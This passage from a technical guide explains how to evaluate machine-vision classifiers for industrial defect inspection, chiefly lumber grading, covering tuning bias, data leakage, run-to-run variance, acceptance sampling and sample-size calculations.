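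Even these figures can be too optimistic if the researchers choose the threshold using the test answers, which a plant can't do in production. Pfab and Rothering measured the difference for classifiers meant to clear at least 40% of false alarms while letting through at most 1% of real defects. When they chose the best threshold afterwards, one model cleared an average of 92.5% of false alarms within the 1% limit. When they fixed the threshold in advance, its average score was 0.16. This score equals the share of false alarms cleared if a run meets the limit, and is zero or negative if it doesn't.

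### Misses by defect type and severity

A single miss rate mostly reflects the most common defect. In Ünsalan's data, 1,508 of the 2,094 defective windows contained dry knots, which have sharp edges and are easier to detect than sound knots, which have vague ones. The classifier detected 89.1% of defective windows overall, so it could have caught every dry knot and still missed about 39% of the other defective windows. The study doesn't give detection rates for each defect type, so a mill worried about splits or resin pockets could not tell how well the method finds them.

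Some defects may also be nearly invisible to the sensor. Sui and colleagues found that certain electrode defects show up mainly in X-rays and leave little trace on the surface. A system with only a camera would probably miss most of these, but it could still have a good overall detection rate if the test contained few of them. The researchers' test set has 53 pinholes and 20 cases of debonding because those are the samples they collected, and a factory may see a different mix.

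Defects of different severity also need separate figures. A missed knot counts as one error whether it is 2 mm over the limit or twice the permitted size, but a customer is much more likely to complain about the larger one.

### The minimum table to ask for

The German guideline *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (VDI/VDE/VDMA, 2017) calls for buyers and suppliers to define the miss and false-reject rates, set limits for them and test them when the buyer accepts the system. A buyer should ask for at least the following table, which uses invented figures for a mill where 1% of boards are defective and the threshold is 0.25.

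| Reference result | Boards in test | Errors in test | Error rate | Boards per 10,000 in production | Errors expected per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 5,000 | 100 rejected | 2% | 9,900 | 198 |
| Small knots (grade B) | 900 | 27 accepted | 3% | 90 | 2.7 |
| Blue stain (grade C) | 80 | 8 accepted | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Exposed pith (grade C) | 20 | 15 accepted | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |
| All defects | 1,000 | 50 accepted | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |

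This classifier has the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-reject rate as the one in the earlier example, but it accepts three out of four boards with exposed pith. If a new supply of logs raised the number of boards with exposed pith from 2 to 12 in every 100 defective boards, and lowered the number with small knots from 90 to 80, the overall detection rate would drop to 88% even though the classifier had not changed.

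The table should give counts as well as percentages, because 15 misses out of 20 boards is much weaker evidence than 1,500 out of 2,000. If the classifier assigns more than two grades, the buyer also needs the full confusion matrix. The supplier should state the threshold and confirm that it was fixed before the test. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) follows this practice and reports false rejects per 1,000 good components, which a production manager can compare with the line's output.

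That study also counts whole components, although its model examines separate images of each one. The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. Each of Vieira's images covers a fifteenth of a board's length. If a classifier falsely rejected 2% of good images, and a mill rejected any board with at least one rejected image, all 15 images of a good board would have to pass. If the errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so the mill would reject about 26% of its good boards.

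## Data splits, tuning and variation between training runs

An error table is only trustworthy if nobody used the test boards to build the classifier. Developers can break this rule without noticing, because they make many small choices and are tempted to pick whichever option scores best on those boards. They choose the size of a neural network, how fast it learns, which measurements of the image it receives and where to put the decision threshold. Researchers call most of these settings hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the weights that training adjusts, and the search for good values tuning.

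### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Suppose a developer tries 100 settings, each of which would grade exactly 90% of the mill's boards correctly, and scores them all on 100 validation boards. By luck, some will get 86 boards right and others 94. If their errors are independent, the best will typically get 96 or 97 right. A developer who picks that setting will expect about 97% accuracy in production but get 90%.

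In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because different settings tend to fail on the same difficult boards. It grows with the number of settings tried and shrinks as the validation set gets larger. The validation scores are still useful for choosing a setting, but the chosen setting's score is too high because the developer picked it partly for its luck on the validation boards. For this reason, *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) says developers should use the test set only once, after choosing every option. A developer who changes a setting after seeing the test score and then tests again is using the test set as a second validation set.

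A reader can sometimes detect this from the published figures. Vieira tested the Brazilian classifiers on 94 images, and the thesis also lists 11 accuracies from tuning two kinds of network. Ten of the 11 correspond to a whole number of images out of 94. For example, 0.8617 is 81/94. The exception, 0.7950, falls between 74/94 and 75/94 and may be a misprint.

These fractions show only that the tuning set was probably the same size as the test set. There is stronger evidence for the neural network that used texture measurements, which Vieira very probably tuned on the test images. Seven of the eight settings tried in tuning had an accuracy of 0.8617 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.7475, and the confusion matrix from the final test gives the same two figures. Since kappa depends on the mix of grades as well as the errors, a match to four decimal places would be unlikely if the images were different.

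The damage was small here because seven of the eight settings scored the same, so choosing among them gained nothing. The deep network's results are harder to interpret. With its three settings, it classified 73, 77 and 76 images correctly during tuning, but the final confusion matrix shows only 71. Vieira may have used different images for the final test, or trained the network again with a worse result. Either way, the best tuning score (81.9%) would have been a poor guide to the final one (75.5%).

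### Nested cross-validation, step by step

A single split of a small collection leaves few images for testing, and Vieira's test set had only ten of grade C. Cross-validation avoids this problem by using every image for testing. The developer divides the images into, say, ten equal parts called folds, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every fold has been tested. In stratified cross-validation, each fold has roughly the same mix of grades.

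If the developer does this for 100 settings and reports the best average, the score is inflated just as before. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by repeating the whole search inside each training set:

1. Set fold 1 aside for testing.
2. Divide the images in the other nine folds into training and validation parts, several times over. Train a classifier with each candidate setting on the training parts and score it on the validation parts.
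3. Pick the setting with the best average validation score and use it to train a new classifier on all nine folds.
4. Score this classifier once on fold 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each of the other folds, searching from scratch each time.
6. Average the ten test scores.

The ten searches may pick different settings, so the average describes the whole procedure of tuning and training, not one classifier. To get a classifier to install, the developer runs the search once more on all the images. That classifier learns from slightly more images, so the average usually slightly underestimates its accuracy.

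Every choice that depends on the images, including the threshold and which measurements to use, should be made inside the search. If a developer uses all the images to find the most informative measurements and only then starts cross-validation, the test folds have influenced the result. The drawback is the amount of computing. With 100 settings, ten test folds and nine validation rounds per test fold, the developer must train 9,000 classifiers before training the ten to be tested. That is feasible for a small network, but rarely for a deep one that takes hours to train.

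### A tuning study on the Brazilian images

Roder, Passos and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Selection and Hyperparameter Fine-tuning in Artificial Neural Networks*, used nested ten-fold cross-validation on the same 374 images from the Brazilian mill. Their classifier was an older type, a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its inputs were 38 measurements of each image's texture. Twelve came from counts of how often particular grey levels occur side by side, and 26 from comparisons of each pixel with its neighbours.

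Roder and colleagues tuned the number of units in the hidden layer (from 2 to 60), two numbers that control how the network learns, and the choice of measurements. The 38 measurements alone allow 2³⁸ subsets, or about 275 billion, which is too many to try them all. The researchers instead used particle swarm optimisation with 30 candidate settings and 300 rounds, so each search evaluated 9,000 candidates. In each round, a candidate moves partly towards the best setting it has found so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found, with some randomness added. The researchers ran the process ten times and scored it by balanced accuracy.

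| Method | Validation | Test | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default settings, all 38 measurements | 0.752 ± 0.008 | 0.755 ± 0.077 | +0.003 |
| Swarm tunes the network only | 0.834 ± 0.015 | 0.779 ± 0.042 | −0.055 |
| Swarm selects the measurements only | 0.850 ± 0.015 | 0.798 ± 0.087 | −0.052 |
| Swarm does both | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 0.794 ± 0.062 | −0.056 |

All three tuned methods scored lower in testing than in validation, while the default network, which nobody had chosen for its validation score, scored about the same. Choosing settings whose validation scores were high by luck would produce this pattern. Tuning both parts seemed to raise balanced accuracy by 0.098 in validation, but the gain in testing was 0.039, so without the separate test folds the researchers would have reported a gain two and a half times as large.

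Even the smaller gain may be due to chance. Roder and colleagues compared the methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which measures how consistently paired differences favour one method and gives more weight to larger differences. In validation, the comparison with the default network gave p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with ten pairs, so the tuned network must have done better in all ten. In testing, p was 0.275, which means that a difference at least this large would occur in more than a quarter of such experiments if the two methods were equally good.

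The swarm search scored 0.850 in validation, only slightly above the 0.845 from a random search of the same size, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.131). A supplier's sophisticated search method is therefore not much of a selling point for a mill unless it beats random search with the same number of trials.

Roder and colleagues say that the validation figures cover ten executions, but don't specify whether the ± for testing is the spread over runs or over folds. A rough calculation suggests that it is the spread over folds. If the network grades 95% of A images, 88% of B images and 55% of C images correctly, its balanced accuracy is about 0.79. Chance alone would then give single-fold scores a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with about 0.025 for averages over all ten folds. The reported values range from 0.042 to 0.087, which includes the single-fold figure but is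 entirely above the figure for averages.

The single-fold spread is large because the collection has only 53 C images, or about five per fold. Grading one C image differently changes that fold's balanced accuracy by (1/5.3)/3, or about 0.06, which is more than the gain from tuning. The tuned network may well be better, but this collection is too small to show this. The paper's conclusion that the accuracy supports industrial use depends on the same few C images.

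### How information leaks from the test set

Nested cross-validation prevents inflated scores from tuning, but it doesn't help if closely related images end up in different folds. Suppose a developer cuts photographs of 200 boards into 3,000 patches and splits the patches at random. Nearly every board then has patches in both the training set and the test set. A network can learn to recognise a board by its colour, grain or saw marks and give its test patches the grade it learned for that board. It would score well in the test without having learned much about defects, and what it learned about those boards wouldn't help it grade new ones.

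In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of splitting the same images. They cut photographs of 46 used gearbox parts into 15,588 patches and labelled each one acceptable or defective. Most parts had mainly acceptable patches or mainly defective ones, so a network that recognised the part could often guess the label. When the researchers split the patches at random, every fully trained network had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 96%. The scores fell when they put the two sides of the gear teeth in different sets, and fell again when they kept all the patches from each part in the same set. When they trained on some categories of component and tested on another, the average F1 scores were between 63% and 71%.

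Not all of that drop was due to leakage, because classifying a synchroniser ring is harder for a network trained without any such rings than for one trained on other examples. The result with separate parts is most relevant to a plant that will only inspect the same few types of part. A plant that expects new types also needs the lower figure, for types absent from the training data.

Cameras also produce near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of the same product on a conveyor. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, assembled a large collection of photographs of retired data-centre hardware and found that, with a random split, 75% of the test images would have a near-duplicate in the training set. Near-duplicates in training raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when another model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 points when humans had labelled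 them.

The likely reason is that the labelling model gave both copies of a photograph the same wrong label. A classifier that memorised that label from the training copy would then be marked correct for repeating it on the test copy. If so, leakage is most harmful when related images also share errors in their reference grades. This would happen at a mill if one grader graded each whole board and the developer copied that grade to all the board's patches.

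A shared batch is harder to spot, because the images don't look alike. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2021), in *Wood identification based on longitudinal section images by using deep learning*, trained networks to recognise 11 hardwood species from scans of 3,158 boards. They split the data by board, so no board had patches on both sides of the split, and their best network identified 98.2% of boards correctly. But all the alder images differed from the others in resolution and shape, and dark processing stains were most common on the maple boards. Wu and colleagues warn that the high accuracy on alder patches may not carry over to real use and that the stains may have helped the networks slightly. Splitting by board can't remove these clues, because different boards of the same species can share them.

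Information can also leak through the reference grades. Bauer and colleagues rechecked the labels of patches that their trained networks had misclassified, then trained new networks and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the number of wrong predictions fell from 1,161 to 390. Many of the corrections were probably right, but this review misses any mistake that the grader and the network share. A plant that cleans its labels this way still needs independent grades for its test set.

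### Splitting by board, log, batch or date

The remedy is to group related images and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by board keeps patches and repeated frames of the same board together. Splitting by log also keeps neighbouring boards together, which can show slices of the same knot. Splitting by batch or date does the same for boards that share a supplier, a lamp, a dirty lens or a day when the grader made more mistakes than usual. Using the latest weeks as the test set also makes the test resemble actual use, since an installed classifier always grades boards made after its training data were collected.

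Records of which tree and board each image came from are easy to keep while collecting images but often impossible to recover later. Wu and colleagues could not split their data by tree because buyers of industrial lumber don't learn which tree a board came from. They acknowledge that this may have made their accuracy look too high, though they consider it extremely unlikely that two boards in a package come from the same tree. A sawmill that saws its own logs can avoid this problem by marking them before sawing. In the Brazilian data, it isn't clear whether the 374 images show 374 boards or several parts of fewer boards, so different folds in the 2023 study may have contained images of the same board.

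When records are missing, software can group similar images instead. *VISION Datasets* (2023), a collection for testing industrial inspection methods, linked images with similar defects and images with the same product serial number, then kept linked images together. But grouping by similarity can make groups too large. In an early version of the grouping by Lobandi and colleagues, if A resembled B and B resembled C, all three went into one group, and 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds ended up in a single group. Images of clear pine could well have the same problem, so board and batch numbers are safer than similarity wherever they exist.

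A plant can also check an inherited split for leakage. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), researchers added leaked images in small steps to a clean split of driving scenes. Detection scores rose by more than 12% in each of the first two steps. When the split already contained leakage, adding more never raised them by more than 5%. If adding leaked images barely changes the score, the original split was probably leaking already. The thresholds would be different for boards, but the check needs only a few extra training runs.

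Different items can also be related because they appear in the same image. In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images*, Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues (2026) used 799 hazelnut kernels, X-rayed up to eight at a time. Kernels in the same X-ray may look alike because they share imaging conditions, so the researchers kept them on the same side of the split. They also repeated the whole experiment with the kernels split individually, which is a useful check when a developer doesn't know whether a shared image matters. Splitting by group takes almost no extra work if the records exist, so it is the sensible default.

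Engineers who check a system may be less aware of leakage than those who build it. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on vision systems for cars. Everyone in the implementation group had encountered leakage, in industry or in their own projects, but nobody in the design or verification groups recalled a specific case. One participant had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random. Another blamed constant re-splitting, which eventually leaves no images that the developers haven't already used. A buyer should therefore ask the people who trained the classifier, and not only those who signed off the test, how the data was split.

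### Where the variation between runs comes from

Training the same network twice on the same images usually gives two slightly different classifiers. The program starts from random weights, goes through the images in random order and often flips or crops them at random. A number called the random seed determines all these choices. The classifier also varies with the training data and the outcome of tuning.

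Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of variation affected results in five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They varied one source at a time, with 200 training runs for each source and 20 repetitions of each tuning method. Drawing a different sample of data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the tuning caused about as much as changing the weights. In the three classification tasks, the limited size of the test set explained most of the variation from the data sample.

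Changing only the random seed can still change a classifier's accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on a standard set of photographs with 10,000 different seeds. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points, but individual runs ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With larger networks pretrained on a large image collection, 50 seeds gave a range of about 0.5 points. A developer who tries many seeds and reports the best result can therefore gain a point or so of accuracy without improving the method.

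Changing the random seed can also greatly affect newer models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of the data and training changes they had spent weeks interpreting. Three runs are too few to tell how often a score drops this far, and an inspection network is a very different kind of model. But the example shows why an average can mislead when most runs agree and an occasional one fails badly.

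Wu and colleagues had a comparable failure with lumber when they trained one type of network five times, each on a different selection of boards. One of the five trained networks failed to identify hickory. The collection had only 13 hickory boards, so the failure barely affected overall accuracy, although a buyer of hickory would have noticed it immediately.

In small collections, the choice of test items can account for much of the spread in results. Sportelli and colleagues kept the seed for the initial weights fixed and repeated their experiment with five different splits. The best combination of networks had a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Each test set had about 23 healthy kernels, so grading one of them differently would change that set's balanced accuracy by about 2.2 points.

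### When the spread matters to a plant

A mill that installs a classifier and never changes its weights has one error rate on a given mix of boards. Whether other training seeds would have produced a better or worse classifier does not affect the mill's customers. The mill needs a precise measurement of the classifier it installed, and the precision depends on the number of test boards. However, if the developer trained 20 classifiers and delivered the one with the best test score, that score is too high and the mill needs a new test set.

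A plant that retrains needs to know the spread between training runs and plan for the worst run, because it will get a new classifier each time. Suppose a mill retrains every month and can tolerate a miss rate of 3%. Its classifiers have an average miss rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, each new classifier has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit, and the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 24%.

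Testing every retrained classifier before release would catch most of the bad ones. But a plant that keeps retraining until a classifier passes is selecting by luck again. If each unacceptable classifier has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The release procedure should limit the number of attempts and use fresh test boards after a failure.

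### Comparing two classifiers fairly

When two finished classifiers grade the same boards, the comparison depends on the boards that only one of them gets right. Suppose classifier X grades 950 of 1,000 boards correctly and classifier Y 935. If the mill treats these results as coming from separate samples of boards, the difference is not significant (p is about 0.15). But suppose both are wrong on the same 40 boards, X alone is right on 25 and Y alone on 10. If the classifiers were equally good, those 35 boards should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, requires each classifier's result on every board, which a supplier can easily provide. The boards must also be independent, so 15 images of one board shouldn't count as 15 results.

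McNemar's test compares two particular classifiers. To compare two training methods, a developer has to train each of them several times, and usually does so with cross-validation. The scores from the folds look like independent measurements but aren't. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have eight of their nine folds in common, so an unusual group of boards affects most of the runs. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of *k* scores when each has variance *V* and the average correlation between them is *ρ*:

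variance of the average = *V*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *ρV*

An ordinary test includes only the first term, which shrinks towards zero as the number of scores grows, while the second term approaches *ρV*. A developer could repeat ten-fold cross-validation 100 times on the Brazilian images and collect 1,000 scores. Almost any difference would then be significant in an ordinary test, even though all the scores came from the same 374 images.

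A common correction, from Nadeau and Bengio, replaces 1/*k* in the formula for the variance of the average difference with 1/*k* plus the ratio of test images to training images. Suppose one method beats another by an average of 0.039 over ten folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. An ordinary paired t-test gives t = 0.039/(0.05 × √0.1) = 2.47, which is significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.04). With the correction, 0.1 becomes 0.1 + 1/9 = 0.211 and t falls to 1.70, which is not significant (p is about 0.12). The correction is approximate, but it is much safer than treating the folds' results as independent.

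Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often different ways of comparing methods give the wrong answer. When they compared one run of each method, they wrongly found a winner in about 10% of cases where there was no real difference, and missed about 75% of real improvements. They recommend training both methods on many different splits and counting how often one beats the other. They accept a method as better only if its win rate is clearly above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. In their simulations, this rule had a false-alarm rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of real improvements.

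### What a supplier should report

A buyer can judge most of these issues from a short description of how the supplier produced the score. It should include:

- how many settings and seeds the supplier tried, which images it used to choose among them, and how many times it consulted the test set;
- whether it split the data by image, board, log, batch or date, with the number of groups and the number of defective parts in each set;
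- whether the score belongs to the classifier on offer or is an average over several training runs;
- for repeated runs, the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, as Picard recommends, with the miss rate for each defect type in the worst run;
- whether each ± covers seeds, folds, complete repetitions of the tuning or a sample of boards.

The supplier should include a simple alternative in the same test, such as the default settings or a random search. The 2023 study is more informative than most because it includes both and reports the results that weakened its case. If two classifiers score too closely to tell which is better, the mill can choose the cheaper or simpler one, though they can still perform differently on new material.

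## How many parts must be tested

A fair test can still be too small. Suppose a classifier catches all 20 defective boards in a mill's test. A classifier that misses one defective board in ten would also catch all 20 about 12% of the time, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Before testing, the mill should therefore work out how many defective boards the test needs.

### Tests that allow no misses

If a classifier's miss rate is *p*, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of catching a randomly chosen defective part, and a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of catching *n* independent ones. For 95% confidence, a classifier whose miss rate is exactly at the limit should have no more than a 5% chance of catching them all. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives

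*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − maximum miss rate)

rounded up to a whole part.

| Maximum miss rate | Defective parts needed, with no misses | Parts to search if 1% are defective |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | about 5,900 |
| 2% | 149 | about 14,900 |
| 1% | 299 | about 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 299,500 |

As a shortcut, if the classifier catches all of *n* defective parts, the test supports an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its miss rate. To support the claim suggested earlier for the Brazilian mill, that the classifier approves at most 2% of B and C boards, the mill would need to test 149 such boards without a miss. If it wanted the same assurance for exposed pith alone, it would need 149 boards with exposed pith. The formula also works for false rejects, but the good boards needed for that test are easy to find.

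### Intervals for tests with errors

When a classifier makes errors in a test, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the result. For *x* errors in *n* parts, the upper end of a 95% interval is the error rate at which *x* or fewer errors would occur in 2.5% of such tests. The lower end is the rate at which *x* or more would occur in 2.5% of them.

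Vieira's neural network recognised none of the ten grade C images in the test, and the SVM recognised one. The 95% confidence interval is 0% to 31% for none in ten and 0.3% to 45% for one in ten, so ten images are too few to show which classifier is better at recognising grade C. In the team's later test on all 374 images, a neural network recognised 14 of 53 grade C images, or 26%, which is within the interval for none in ten.

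When the requirement is a maximum miss rate, only the upper end of the confidence interval matters, so the whole 5% chance of error can be assigned to that side. Vieira's perfect result on the 56 merged B and C images gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/56), or 5.2%. A classifier that approves one defective board in twenty could plausibly have produced that result.

The later KNN test had a miss rate of 9.6%, well above that limit. A classifier with that miss rate would have had about a 0.4% chance of rejecting all 56 images, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

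For the earlier comparison of 15 misses on 20 boards with 1,500 on 2,000, the intervals are 51% to 91% and 73% to 77%.

### A bargain between buyer and supplier

A test that allows no misses protects the buyer, but it can reject a supplier's classifier that is well within the limit. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% limit, has a 53% chance of missing at least one of 149 defective boards and failing the test.

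Manufacturers developed acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery after checking only some of it. To set a plan, the buyer and supplier agree on one quality level that should pass and another that should fail. The supplier's risk is the chance that the test rejects a delivery at the passing level, and the buyer's risk is the chance that it accepts one at the failing level. The two sides also agree on the size of each risk. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for the supplier and 10% for the buyer as the usual values.

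*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013) applies the same method to testing a system that repeats a task under constant conditions. For a classifier, each defective part is one trial and each miss is one failure.

Suppose the buyer wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a classifier that misses 2% of defective boards. The supplier wants no more than a 5% chance of failing with one that misses 0.5%. The smallest single test that satisfies both uses 523 defective boards and allows up to five misses. An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true miss rate. These are some points on the curves for the two tests:

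| True miss rate | Chance of passing: 149 boards, no misses allowed | Chance of passing: 523 boards, up to 5 misses allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 47% | 95% |
| 1% | 22% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.2% |

The two tests protect the buyer equally well at the 2% limit. The extra 374 boards mainly protect the supplier of a good classifier, so it is reasonable for the supplier to help pay for them. They also benefit the buyer, who would otherwise reject many good classifiers.

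Truett warns against specifying only one quality level. If a system must fail no more than 10% of the time, and the test allows two failures in 50 trials, a system that fails 5% of the time has only a 54% chance of passing.

Testing in two stages can reduce the average number of parts tested. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 items, with up to three defects allowed, to a two-stage plan that gives nearly the same protection. The inspector first tests 88 items, accepts the lot if there is at most one defect, and rejects it if there are four or more. If there are two or three, the inspector tests another 88 items and accepts the lot if the total is at most four. A mill could test a classifier the same way, provided it sets the rules for both stages in advance, because adding boards until the result looks good would increase the buyer's risk.

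### The German acceptance guideline

The German guideline series VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 covers this kind of acceptance test for machine vision. In Part 3, VDI (2017) says that classifying systems are too varied for one general assessment scheme, so it offers procedures and typical examples. Its main example is inspecting blister packs, first a single pocket and then the whole pack, which is similar to grading an image and then a board.

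According to *VDMA announces VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3 machine vision standard* (2017), Part 3 also compares catalogues of sample parts with products from current production as sources of test parts. A catalogue can include rare defects and allows the same test to be repeated, but someone has to choose the parts. Current production has the real mix of parts but few defective ones.

Part 3.1, from VDI (2020), describes four ways to test classification performance:

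- **Acceptance sample set:** the system inspects an agreed set of parts, and the buyer checks the results against acceptance criteria. This needs parts with reliable reference grades.
- **Hypothesis test:** the two sides draw up a sampling plan in advance, with a sample size and an acceptance limit. This needs agreed error rates and risks, as in the example with 523 boards.
- **Analysis of selectivity:** this examines how well the system separates the classes, using the numerical features on which it bases its decisions. There is a variant for when only a few sample parts are available.
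- **Analysis of feature distributions:** this also needs the numerical features, and looks at how their values are spread.

Numerical features can give more information per tested part than a count of correct and incorrect decisions. If a system rejects stains larger than 100 mm², a good part with a 20 mm² stain passes by a wide margin and one with a 98 mm² stain barely passes, but the count records both as correct. For a neural network, the closest equivalent is usually its score, which the supplier may have to make available for the test.

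All four methods require classification limits that stay constant over time, so VDI considers them unsuitable for systems that change their own classification during use. A mill can meet this condition by freezing the classifier, but each retrained version then needs its own test. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance written for nuclear plant inspection, suggests keeping the approved version frozen while a second copy learns from new data. Inspectors can't use the second copy's results until it has been approved too.

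The buyer and supplier should agree on the test before signing a contract. Metrology News' *Image Processing VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 2 Standard Clarified and Expanded* reports that a 2024 draft of Part 2, which covers specifications, calls for the information needed to plan the acceptance test.

### Probability-of-detection curves

Engineers in non-destructive testing, who look for cracks in aircraft, bridges and power plants without damaging them, have long faced a shortage of test defects. A common target is to detect at least 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. For a 10% miss rate, the earlier formula gives 29 test flaws, and the inspection must find all of them.

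*Sample Size Requirements*, part of the Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design for aircraft structures, explains that a system fails the test if it misses one of 29 cracks. A system that detects 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. Inspecting the same 29 cracks twice does not count as testing 58, because repeated inspections of one crack are not independent.

A factory has no particular reason to copy this target. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) reports that the 90% and 95% figures are arbitrary, though engineers still treat them as best practice. A plant that can tolerate only 2% misses would need to test far more than 29 parts.

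A probability-of-detection curve shows how the chance of detection changes with the size of the flaw. If the inspection records only hits and misses, engineers usually fit a logistic model:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*a*)

Here *P* is the probability of detecting a flaw of size *a*, and β₀ and β₁ are the values that make the observed hits and misses most likely. The handbook recommends at least 60 flaws across the range of sizes, plus at least twice as many sites without flaws to measure false alarms. Flaws that the system almost always finds, or almost always misses, add little information.

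Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve to a neural network's results on 239 photographs of cracks of known length. They obtained β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858, with *a* in millimetres. The curve gives a 52% chance of detecting a 10 mm crack, 89% for a 100 mm crack and 95% for a 300 mm crack. It reaches 90% at about 117 mm, a length at which a widely used curve for human visual inspection gives 75%.

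The comparison probably favours the network. Kompanets and colleagues knew the crack lengths because inspectors had marked them on the bridges, so the test contained no cracks that the inspectors had missed. The network may also have learned to use the marks as clues. The researchers also set a very low threshold, which produced false alarms in 20% of images.

A sawmill could fit the same kind of curve to knot diameter. The curve would show whether the classifier mostly misses knots just over the limit or also much larger ones. The method suits defects that become easier to detect as they grow, which may not be true of faint stain.

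Using the strength of the inspection signal, rather than only counting hits and misses, can reduce the number of flaws needed. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) gives a NASA method with tables for as few as ten flaws. The method depends on assumptions about how the signals are distributed and how they grow with flaw size. Kompanets and colleagues considered using their network's confidence scores similarly, but counted hits and misses because the scores did not meet the usual statistical assumptions.

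### Finding enough defective parts

The simplest way to get more defective parts is to collect them over time. If exposed pith occurs on 2 boards in 10,000, as in the earlier example table, a mill would have to search about 745,000 boards to find 149 cases. Taking boards only from the reject pile is quicker, but it leaves out the defects that the existing inspection misses, which may also be the hardest for the classifier.

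An enriched sample includes most of the rejects and a smaller share of the accepted boards. The mill then gives each board a weight equal to the number of production boards it represents. Suppose the existing inspection rejects 1,200 of 100,000 boards, and a panel regrades all the rejects and a random one in twenty of the accepted boards:

| Existing inspection | Boards regraded | Defective boards found | Missed by the classifier | Weight |
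|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejected | 1,200 | 800 | 24 | 1 |
| Accepted | 4,940 | 10 | 4 | 20 |

Without weights, the miss rate is 28/810, or 3.5%. With weights, it is (24 + 4 × 20) / (800 + 10 × 20), or 10.4%. The panel regrades 6,140 boards instead of 100,000, but the result depends heavily on ten of them. The interval for four misses in ten is 12% to 74%, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, even if all the other figures were exact.

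Plants can also make defects deliberately. Koshti and colleagues list cutting, drilling, laser notching and loading a part until it cracks as methods. An artificial flaw may be easier or harder to detect than a natural one of the same size, so engineers need to compare the signals from both. A mill can scratch a defect-free board or cut a split into it, but it can't make a natural knot, so it would do better to select logs likely to contain knots.

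### Synthetic images help training more than testing

Developers can also generate images of defects, and many now use diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection*, Güğül, Levi and Acar (2026) used four real images of scratches to generate 150 synthetic ones on photographs of defect-free surfaces. Adding these to the training data raised average precision from 78.8% to 83.3% on 129 other real images. The researchers work for an inspection company and used its private data, but the result is fairly convincing because they tested on real scratches.

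Kühn (2026), in *SynSur*, found that synthetic images could not replace real training data, but helped when real examples were scarce. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, made defects from noise patterns instead of a diffusion model. A classifier trained on these had an ROC area of only 0.70 on real defects in reusable containers. Adding 10% of the available real defects to the training data raised it to 0.88. On a public benchmark of textures, synthetic defects alone gave 0.995, so the benchmark result poorly predicted performance on the factory task.

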